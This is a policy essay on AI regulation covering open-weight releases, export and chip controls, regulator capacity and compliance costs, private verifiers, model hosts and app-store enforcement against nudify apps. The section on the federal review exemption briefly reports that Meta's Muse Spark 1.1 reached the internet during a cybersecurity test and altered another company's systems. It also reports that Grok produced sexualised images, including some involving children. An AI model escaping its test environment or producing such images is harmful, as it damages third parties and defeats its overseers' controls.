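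A test that applies equally to open and closed models still affects their developers differently. If A's model fails, A can add a filter, monitor its customers and release the model anyway. C can't rely on those measures once it publishes the weights, so it may have to keep its model closed or weaken it. This is reasonable if the danger is real, because C's release would be harder to control. The difference also means that a test with many false alarms would hurt open developers most, and that a regulator close to the leading closed firms could badly damage their competitors.

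Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

American courts might limit a regulator's power to refuse permission to publish weights. It is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. Published criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would be sensible even if weights are not speech, because they also reduce the opportunity for favouritism.

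The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving leading labs protection from antitrust law in exchange for publishing model weights. The labs want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats. To get it, they would have to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give the labs a reason to publish, but someone would still have to decide what counts as passing.

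### The exemption from the federal review

The voluntary American review of frontier models, set up under the June order, leaves out open models. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August. The unpublished framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It also says it does not restrict open models after their release.

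*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies, while Axios mentions no such limit. The difference matters little for Chinese developers, who have no reason to volunteer for review. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

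The exemption matters more for American developers such as Meta. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. In August Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy objects that it makes no sense to test 1.2 less rigorously because of that plan. He is right that the exemption is backwards as a safety measure, since a missed fault is harder to correct once the weights are published. The exemption may make more sense as industrial policy if the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones, as Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests.

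The exemption may not last. On the day of the meetings, officials told the industry they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers lose control, but only at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor chokepoint because nobody can practically contain a file that is already available worldwide. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule controlled exports of certain closed weights but excluded published ones. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

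Extending export controls to open models would also have drawbacks. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy the essence of open access, and that the controls would do little to prevent domestic misuse.

The June directive showed that the government can act quickly against a hosted model, because the developer still controls access. But the law is unsettled even for hosted models. One question, raised in Harvard Law Review, is whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to its model and receives a reply.

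Chips are easier to control because a developer needs thousands of them to train a large model. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends chip controls to remote computing. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

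Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated speed, so 750 of them would need about 20 months to train C's model but less than four hours for D's fine-tuning. The rule can therefore slow the training of large new models, but it won't stop people from altering existing ones.

The rule may already be having some effect. Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one source expected the rule to delay the model until early 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the American labs' defences against distillation account for part of Z.ai's delay. The effect also depends on whether Chinese chips can sustain long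 training runs. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 a critical year for finding out.

### Case C and the limits of national law

Suppose C is Chinese, and the American government learns that C's next model will match the cyber skills of Mythos Preview. The government can't order C to test the model or keep the weights private. If C has no American office or assets, a fine would be hard to collect. Sanctions could stop American firms from dealing with C, but attackers could still download the model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, in response to the distillation allegations. The government was relying more on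 procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

C's own government could block the release. In July, China's commerce ministry was reportedly discussing tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad (Trivium China Podcast, *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*). By October the ministry had a proposal for new controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes this as a sign that Beijing can stop weights from going abroad, though it isn't doing so now. But China might use that power to protect its own technology, and a model it considers safe to export could still endanger an American hospital.

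MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to cooperate with China on a narrow list of shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. To gain leverage, he would bar any model, open or closed, from the American market unless it complied with American safety rules. This would matter to C only if it sold, or hoped to sell, API access to American customers.

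## What regulators and small developers can bear

MacCarthy proposes keeping unsafe models out of the American market, which would require officials who can find those models, test them and act against sellers who ignore the rules. Complying with the rules also costs money. The enforcement work and the compliance costs both depend heavily on how many models and people a trigger covers.

### Four costs and how they grow

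A regulator has to find out whom the law covers, test models, check documents and pursue anyone who refuses to comply. The workload for each task grows with a different factor.

| Task | What makes it grow | Developer trigger | Capability trigger | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding who is covered | Everyone who might be covered, including those who turn out not to be | Easy, since the firms are few and their spending is in their accounts | Hard, since anyone might train or alter a capable model | Moderate, since most deployers are registered businesses |
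| Testing models | Models, major updates and the number of dangers to test for | The models of five to ten firms | More models each year as the capability gets cheaper | Little, if deployers assess their own systems |
| Checking documents | Covered firms, models or uses | A few long reports | Many reports | Possibly one for every use |
| Enforcing | People who refuse, especially if they are abroad or anonymous | Few, and with money to pay fines | Many, some with no assets | Many, but easy to find |

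A register could shift some of the search to customers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers of the most advanced models give the government confidential details of each model's size, training data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers face penalties for failing to check that a new employee may work in the country. This would help with foreign firms that sell access, because they would have to register to find customers. It would help less with the open-weight firm in case C, since people who download free weights don't buy anything. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs a model only internally should have to check the register.

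Enforcement can take a lot of work even when the duty is simple. According to Mondaq, the EU's AI Office questioned more than 30 companies in August about missing training-data summaries, and these companies had also stayed out of its informal talks on compliance. In each formal request to a model provider, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model by testing it.

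### Staff and budgets

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply that Pisonero Hernández reported in June in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times estimate of about 40. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and the two together had 71 people in August, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis).

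The Commission plans to add about 40 posts to the two units, and Politis expects them to be available during 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) put the increase at 38. Even then the Office would have fewer people than outside experts think it needs. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

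The EU AI Office is hiring slowly, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales can't match AI companies' salaries, as Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports. In 2025, the year after its launch, the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By August 2026 it had filled the adviser's post.

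The American centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. CAISSI's director was fired in April within days of being hired, his replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director.

The June 2026 federal draft would have given the centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That $100 million a year would have been ten times the centre's present budget and slightly more than the British institute's.

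The British institute had more than 150 staff by early 2025, according to European Business Review. Because it had no law to enforce, it could spend nearly all its effort on research and testing, while the AI Office also needs people to read documents, answer companies' questions and prepare legal cases.

American states are only starting to build this capacity. On 17 November New York's attorney general announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit will also work on digital scams, data privacy and online safety. Ten days later the unit was still looking for lawyers, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January.

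### How far 40 evaluators can go

If all 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit only evaluated models, they would have 480 person-months a year. The table shows how much time each model would get from this team, and from two larger ones, if there were 15, 165 or 10,000 models to evaluate. A threshold that moves with the frontier would cover about 15 models. The median forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 is 165. The 10,000 is an invented figure for a capability trigger that also covers fine-tuned versions.

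| Team | Time for each of 15 models | Each of 165 models | Each of 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people, the safety unit | 32 person-months | 2.9 person-months | 1 working day |
| 71 people, both enforcement units | 57 person-months | 5.2 person-months | 1.8 working days |
| 160 people, Pour Demain's minimum for 2030 | 128 person-months | 11.6 person-months | 4 working days |

If a thorough evaluation takes four people two months, the unit could complete 60 a year. It could then test 15 models four times each, but only about a third of 165 models once. If there were 10,000 models, it could test fewer than one in a hundred.

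Frequent updates can use up evaluators' time even when the list of models is short. Developers change their models' weights almost weekly (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Fully testing every weekly update to 15 models would require 780 evaluations a year and 520 people to do them. Even a regulator that oversees only the largest developers therefore needs a rule for which updates matter.

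A quick first test would not solve the problem for 10,000 models. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, as in the earlier illustration, about 500 would go on to thorough evaluation, and those alone would occupy more than 330 people for a year. Reading documents takes much less time, but at two days per model it would still require twice the unit's whole staff.

More money would help, but a regulator with ten times the budget could hire ten times as many evaluators only if that many qualified people would take the jobs. A capability trigger that applied to every model would therefore need either an initial screen to select models for the full test or testers outside government.

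### What compliance costs a developer

The best-known official estimates of compliance costs come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. They cover finished products in high-risk uses such as hiring, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of frontier rules. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, the Commission expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. A business using the system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

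These costs rise with the number of systems a firm sells or uses, but others are mostly fixed. A supporting study led by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, estimated that a firm without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The lowest set-up figure is 39% of a year's revenue for a two-person startup with €500,000 in revenue, and about a thousandth of 1% for a firm the size of A.

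The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study to argue that one high-risk system could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS replied that many firms already had a quality management system and would only have to adapt it. Both sides were forecasting before anyone had complied, but their disagreement shows that an average cost can obscure large differences between firms. An established medical-device maker might already have most of the procedures, while a startup would have none.

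Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs a small developer as much as a large one. Testing D's hacking app takes specialists and a simulated network, however few customers D has. If the test cost $200,000, an invented figure, that could be more than D spent building the app. The university group in case E might find it even harder to pay for a test, because it gives its biology model away.

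### When ordinary businesses have duties

Rules on how AI is used spread the burden much further. Texas's HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments. Legislators in at least a dozen states proposed bills with the same basic framework, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

They object mainly to the bill's definition of a decision, which included anything with a material effect on access to a job or service. Social media algorithms choose who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might need an assessment just to post one. Using a language model to draft the job description might also require an assessment. The bill's exemption for small firms might have covered the small business in their example, but the same reasoning applies to a company just above the limit. They add that such rules push decisions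 about AI up to senior management, when businesses often find the best uses of a new technology by letting staff experiment.

A bill like this can place a heavy burden on companies even if the state needs only a small budget to enforce it. Suppose 5,000 companies each have ten covered uses and spend 20 hours a year assessing each one. Together they would spend a million hours a year. If officials read one assessment in a hundred and spent half a day on each, they would need 250 working days, or roughly one full-time employee.

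Texas passed a narrower law later in 2025 without these general assessment duties. HB 1709 was an unusually broad use rule, and a bill limited to final decisions on loans or medical claims would have required far fewer assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that assessments may be reasonable for such decisions.

Europe has longer experience with a law that covers many small firms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data. It exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, but only if their data processing is occasional, unlikely to harm people's rights and free of sensitive data such as health information. Almost every employer processes payroll regularly, so the exemption helped few firms. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees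 and requiring the records only for high-risk processing.

The effect on small developers may have been large. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and cut the number of new ones by half. Some of the lost apps may have mishandled users' data, and the figures don't isolate the effect of paperwork. But a general AI rule could likewise discourage people from starting projects, and those projects would not appear in a regulator's compliance statistics.

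### Cheaper ways to check

Self-certification costs the regulator least. A developer declares that it meets the rules and faces a penalty if the declaration is false. EU legislators have moved toward this approach for some products. A Council of the EU document describes lighter registration for providers who conclude that their system, although used in a high-risk area, performs only narrow or procedural tasks. Self-certification works for facts that an inspector can verify later, such as whether a developer has published a report, but it is less suited to dangerous capabilities because it adds to the incentive to test carelessly.

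Risk-based inspection sends a regulator's staff where they expect the most danger. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement of the AI Act, wants the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In practice, that would make the EU's broad compute trigger work more like a developer trigger. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against spending all the Office's resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, since the Act covers other risks too.

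A few random inspections can keep smaller developers from assuming they won't be inspected. But if a developer saves €100,000 by skipping a test and has a 5% chance of an inspection, the fine has to exceed €2 million to make skipping it unprofitable. A two-person startup couldn't pay that, so the regulator would have to inspect more often or be able to stop the startup's sales.

Sharing tests reduces each developer's fixed cost. If a cyber test costs $5 million to develop and $20,000 to run, 500 developers who share it would pay $30,000 each, while a developer working alone would pay over $5 million. D could also reuse C's results for everything that its fine-tuning hadn't changed. The regulator would have to replace the questions regularly so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

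Exempting small firms altogether is simpler, but it defeats much of the purpose of a capability trigger, which is to cover dangerous models from developers like D and E. Lawmakers could instead exempt small firms from annual reports and written frameworks but still require them to test for the listed danger, at public expense. A small developer whose test finds nothing would have little more to do.

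### Licensed private verifiers

Ball wants private bodies to do most of the regulating. A government commission would license several of them, and a developer could choose one, meet its published safety and security standards and undergo an audit every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer under tort law, which covers compensation for injury and damage. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of its models.

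Because the system is optional, it would appeal most to developers with a lot to lose in court. A has $20 billion in revenue and many customers who might misuse its model, so it would probably join. B would gain little, because it has no customers. D has few assets to lose in a lawsuit, though a certificate might help it win hospitals as clients. Ball imagines specialised bodies for startups that adapt other firms' models, for open-weight models and for biology models. These would suit D, C and E respectively, if they had a reason to join.

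Hadfield proposes a compulsory version, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a non-state group to build a biological weapon than existing non-AI tools do. Licensed companies would compete to turn that outcome into tests and procedures, and every covered developer would have to hire one and stay in good standing with it. The government would supervise these companies instead of every developer. Hadfield compares this with FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities brokers under government oversight, although FINRA has no competitors.

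Competition among verifiers is supposed to attract investment into better ways of testing AI. But the government still has to judge whether the verifiers achieve the outcome it wants. That is feasible for self-driving cars, which have accidents often enough to measure. It is much harder for biological weapons, where a verifier could do poor work for years before anything happened.

The government could retest a sample of approved models. Suppose ten verifiers each approve 100 models a year and the government retests five from each. At eight person-months per evaluation, the 50 retests would take 400 person-months, which the AI Office's safety unit could just about manage. But if a verifier had wrongly approved 10% of its models, five retests would have only a 41% chance of catching one of them, even if the retests made no mistakes. Twenty retests per verifier would raise the chance to 88%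 but need four times the staff.

California legislators have considered similar schemes. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. Illinois's SB 315, which uses the same thresholds as SB 53, includes audit requirements. The June federal draft would have required the largest labs to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast.

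### Who chooses and pays the checker

A verifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, because a dissatisfied client can move to a competitor. Access to records doesn't remove that incentive. Ball and Hadfield both rely on the threat of losing a licence. Under Ball's plan, if the government revokes a verifier's licence, all its clients lose their legal protection, so careful developers should avoid a verifier known to be lax. Hadfield argues that a verifier caught failing would lose its whole market, and that private verifiers are probably no easier for companies to capture than public officials.

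The threat to close a verifier is credible only if its clients can move to another one quickly. Hadfield would therefore require verifiers to make their clients' data portable. In a market of five to ten frontier firms, there may be work for only two or three verifiers, and closing one might leave half the industry without approval. A government might hesitate to close one over anything short of a disaster. A capability trigger that covered hundreds of developers could support more verifiers, but many of the developers would be small and would look for the cheapest one.

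Ball also suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of such people on staff. These rules address personal conflicts of interest but still let developers choose their own verifiers. Random assignment and a common industry fund, which Anthropic has proposed, would address that directly. They would also weaken the competition for clients meant to keep fees down. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a test as consequential as whether a model can help attack a hospital network. Basing contributions on revenue would keep fees low for small developers.

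## Model hosts, cloud providers and app stores

Most small developers rely on other companies to reach the public. They post weights on a hosting site, rent chips from a cloud provider, or sell an app through Apple's or Google's app store. A regulator that could never inspect thousands of developers might instead put duties on the far fewer companies that serve them. Governments already do this with banks, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments.

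These companies differ in what they see and what they can stop, though people often call them all "platforms". Some firms belong in more than one row of the table.

| Type of company | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host, such as Hugging Face, GitHub or Civitai | Files, descriptions, accounts and download counts | New downloads from its own site | Copies people already have |
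| Service that runs models for customers, such as Replicate | Prompts, answers and payment details | One user's access, or a model's availability to all its users | The same model running elsewhere |
| Cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Training or running a model on its machines | Chips the developer owns |
| App store | The app, its description, its developer and its sales | Distribution through the store | Websites that offer the same service |

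*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes an early dispute in which the difference between storing and running a model mattered. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned an open-weight language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The site's chief executive first offered to keep the file available if the researcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try the model in a browser or deploy it with one click. Hugging Face, which had no policy for such cases, eventually blocked the model completely.

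### A host with three million models

Hugging Face had about 300,000 model pages in August 2023. It now hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l’IA ?* puts its annualised revenue at an estimated $150 million, or about $50 per model. If a proper cyber test cost $200,000, as assumed earlier for D's app, one test would use up the annual revenue from 4,000 models.

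A host therefore has to decide which models to remove without testing most of them. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds for acting: what the uploader intends, what people have already done with the model, and what it could do. Intent is the easiest to check, because staff can read the title and description, but an uploader can hide it with a bland description. Evidence of misuse usually arrives after someone has been harmed. Judging what a model could do requires the tests that a host can't afford.

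An automatic screen wouldn't help much by itself, because with this many models it would raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless models, staff would have about 30,000 of them to check.

Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department is looking into whether owning the site would give Nvidia control over a main route by which AI models reach developers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will support models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips.

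The purchase could fund better reviews, but it would create a conflict of interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it would gain from keeping popular models available. It also publishes its own open models and would be reviewing its competitors' uploads. The Indian Express suggests that rival chip makers may become less willing to rely on the site. If they moved to other hosts, regulators would have more companies to deal with.

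### Knowing who the customer is

The lightest duty would be to identify uploaders. This might deter some people and would help police after an attack. Hugging Face already lets developers ask for a downloader's contact details, but Gorwa and Veale found that none of the hosts they studied verified such details. They call unverified forms "friction theatre". Real identity checks would cost more and discourage some legitimate users, such as people who make political satire in countries that punish it.

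Cloud providers are better placed to identify customers because they have to bill them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Such a rule works best when a dangerous project needs an unusually large amount of computing.

At the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, C's training run would take about 11 million chip-hours and E's biology model about 28,000. D's fine-tuning would take about 2,800, which is roughly two weeks on one rented server with eight chips. A reporting threshold could easily pick out C, but one low enough to include D would also cover a large share of ordinary AI startups. The provider still couldn't tell from the bill whether D was training a model to attack networks or to summarise medical notes.

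A provider could learn more by examining what its customers run, but those customers include hospitals and banks with confidential data. It seems better to require providers to check customers' identities and keep records of large computing jobs, and to let investigators ask for more when they have a specific reason. Even then, a developer could split its work among providers or buy its own chips.

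### Test records and restricted downloads

A law could also require uploaders to attach a record of the tests they have run. The host could easily tell if the record was missing, but not whether it was accurate. Licensed verifiers of the kind Hadfield proposes would make this duty more useful, because the host would only have to confirm that a certificate was genuine and matched the uploaded file.

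Requiring a certificate for all three million models would be unreasonable, so the duty could apply only once a model passed a certain number of downloads, or before the host offered to run it for customers. A download threshold would spare most hobbyists but let a dangerous model spread until it reached the threshold. The host could ask for the record before publishing any model that was built from a listed high-risk model or advertised for hacking or biological design.

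Restricting downloads to approved people is a stronger measure, but it fails if one of them shares the file. Meta at first limited its LLaMA model to researchers, but someone quickly put it on BitTorrent, a network where users copy files directly from each other. For the next version, Hugging Face used a list of approved email addresses. Restrictions like this make more sense for a specialist tool with a few hundred known users than for a general model that thousands of companies want.

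### Notices, copies and reports of misuse

Under a notice system, a host acts when an outsider tells it about a dangerous model. The host doesn't have to search for such models itself, but it still has to decide whether to believe the complaint. Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" that would set out what a complainant must show about a model's capabilities or its misuse. A cyber complaint might include the exact version of the model, the test used, the result and what comparable tools can do. Government testing bodies could also send notices, and a host could reasonably give them priority.

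A host that has removed a model should also look for copies. It can recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, but even a small change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, took it offline after an outcry. Other people reverse-engineered it and posted versions on GitHub. GitHub removed them, but Gorwa and Veale found several copies there in autumn 2023.

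Users can also prepare for removals. When Civitai, a site for image models, tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. The site later launched a private storage feature that keeps a model available to a user after Civitai removes it from public view. Shoggoth, another service, used peer-to-peer copying to prevent moderation.

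A duty to report misuse suits services that run models, because they can see a customer trying to break into a network. A model host usually sees only that an account downloaded a file. If the law required hosts to report every suspicious download, they would probably send many useless reports about students and security researchers.

### What the law already expects of hosts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host becomes liable for illegal content only if it knows about that specific content and doesn't remove it quickly. A complaint establishes that knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the problem from it without a detailed investigation. A complaint about a stolen photograph can meet that standard, but working out whether a model can help attack a hospital requires a detailed investigation.

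American law is even more protective, shielding hosts from liability for most kinds of user content. A company that runs a model may have a weaker claim to that protection, because it helps produce the model's answers. British law is stricter in some areas. It treats data that can be converted into an indecent computer-made image of a child much like the image itself, and Gorwa and Veale think this rule could cover some image models.

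The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly place model hosts in any of its categories. Calling them distributors would conflict with the liability rules for user uploads, though regulators can use general product-safety powers to order removals. The Digital Services Act's heaviest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub claimed 11 to 12 million in 2023, so even a host that is central to AI development can be too small for those duties to apply.

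If hosts were liable for every dangerous model they failed to remove, they would have a strong reason to remove any model they had doubts about. GitHub took down a popular video-downloading tool in 2020 after a complaint from the music industry, then restored it when lawyers advised that the complaint was wrong. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar demands.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The stated reason was that the licence of an underlying program banned political use. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether a government had been involved. Hosts that are required to remove dangerous models should therefore also have to publish their reasons and allow appeals. They should be protected if they follow the required steps but make a reasonable mistake.

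### Apps that make sexual images of real people

The best evidence on how intermediaries behave comes from "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Apple and Google both ban sexual apps of this kind. In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 47 in Apple's store and 55 in Google's, although it also counted apps that put people in bikinis or other minimal clothing. Apple said it had removed 24, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*, while Google declined to give a number.

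For its report *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for seven terms, including "nudify" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each with AI-generated photographs of fictional women. It found that 18 of the 46 Apple apps and 20 of the 49 Google apps could undress a woman or show her scantily clad. Those shares, about 40% in each store, apply only to searches likely to find such apps. But the stores also ran ads for some of the apps and suggested search terms that led to more.

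The apps the group found had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, and 31 of them had ratings that made them available to minors. Many had other uses, so most of the downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity. After the investigation, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

Three apps that the group had named in January appeared again in the later Google searches. Two of them now produced bikini images instead of nudes. A lawyer for the third app's developer said Google had investigated the app and found that it followed the rules. Pressure on a store can therefore lead a developer to weaken a harmful feature, even when the app stays available.

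Review also fails because developers describe their apps differently to different audiences. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that many of these apps have tame store descriptions but advertise on pornographic websites. A reviewer who looked only at the store page would miss the intended use.

A company can keep serving repeat offenders even after they have been reported to it. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the ads promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta is a large company that takes payment from its advertisers, so user anonymity or a lack of money explains little of this failure. A duty to act on notices needs penalties for companies that repeatedly ignore them.

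A large developer's model also produced these images. Engadget reports that xAI's chatbot Grok generated around three million sexualised images in 11 days, as well as 22,000 involving children. When the Tech Transparency Project later tested Grok's own apps, they refused to undress women, but another company's app that used Grok through xAI still did. That app's developer said it hadn't known this was possible and tightened the app's settings. In such cases, the app's developer, the app store and the company supplying the model can all act.

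### Two laws against the images

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law deals mainly with the published image, so a victim can request removal without knowing which app produced it. But it does little about images that people keep private or share in places that ignore removal requests.

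The EU has gone further and banned the tools. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not place an AI system on the EU market if it creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate technical safeguards against this, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* summary. The ban also applies to people who use AI for these purposes. Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* (2026) explains that the ban covers general systems that repeatedly produce such images without much modification and lack reasonable safeguards.

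The ban has no threshold for compute, revenue or research spending, so it works much like a compulsory capability trigger. A two-person company that sells a nudify app has the same basic obligation as xAI. As Cnews.cz describes it, the ban might not cover a general image model that produces such images only after someone fine-tunes it, but it would cover the fine-tuned version.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can go to court, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Authorities can have unsafe products withdrawn from the EU market, according to Euronews (2026).

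On the day the EU AI Act's ban on non-consensual nudification apps took effect, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevented these apps from spreading. According to the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, the Commission believes that people often find the apps mainly through app stores, and that search engines are another route. The Commission can therefore press a few large companies while national authorities pursue individual developers.

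It is too early to know whether the ban has reduced the number of images. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make them harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards. Services outside the EU will be harder to control. Gorwa and Veale suggest that authorities could press payment and advertising companies to cut off the worst operators, which might work against foreign sites that need European customers' money.

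### How far this applies to hacking and biology

Nudify apps are unusually easy to judge. A reviewer can upload a fake photograph and see the result in minutes, and the forbidden output has few legitimate uses. Hacking tools are harder to judge because defenders need to know how attacks work. For example, GitHub hosts Metasploit, a collection of attack methods widely used to test security. It includes a method that criminals used in the WannaCry ransomware attack.

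In 2021 GitHub removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, even though researchers normally publish such code after a fix is available. Many security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owned GitHub. After consulting users, GitHub adopted a narrower policy aimed at attackers who used its servers to deliver malicious software. A similar rule for AI would let a host keep a dual-use cyber model available but stop running it for an active attacker.

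A biology model is harder still to judge, because ordinary reviewers can't tell a dangerous molecule from a useful one and can't safely make it to find out. But such models have fewer users, many of them at institutions that could confirm who they are, so restricting access may be less disruptive than it would be for a general language model. Companies that make DNA to order could also check their customers.

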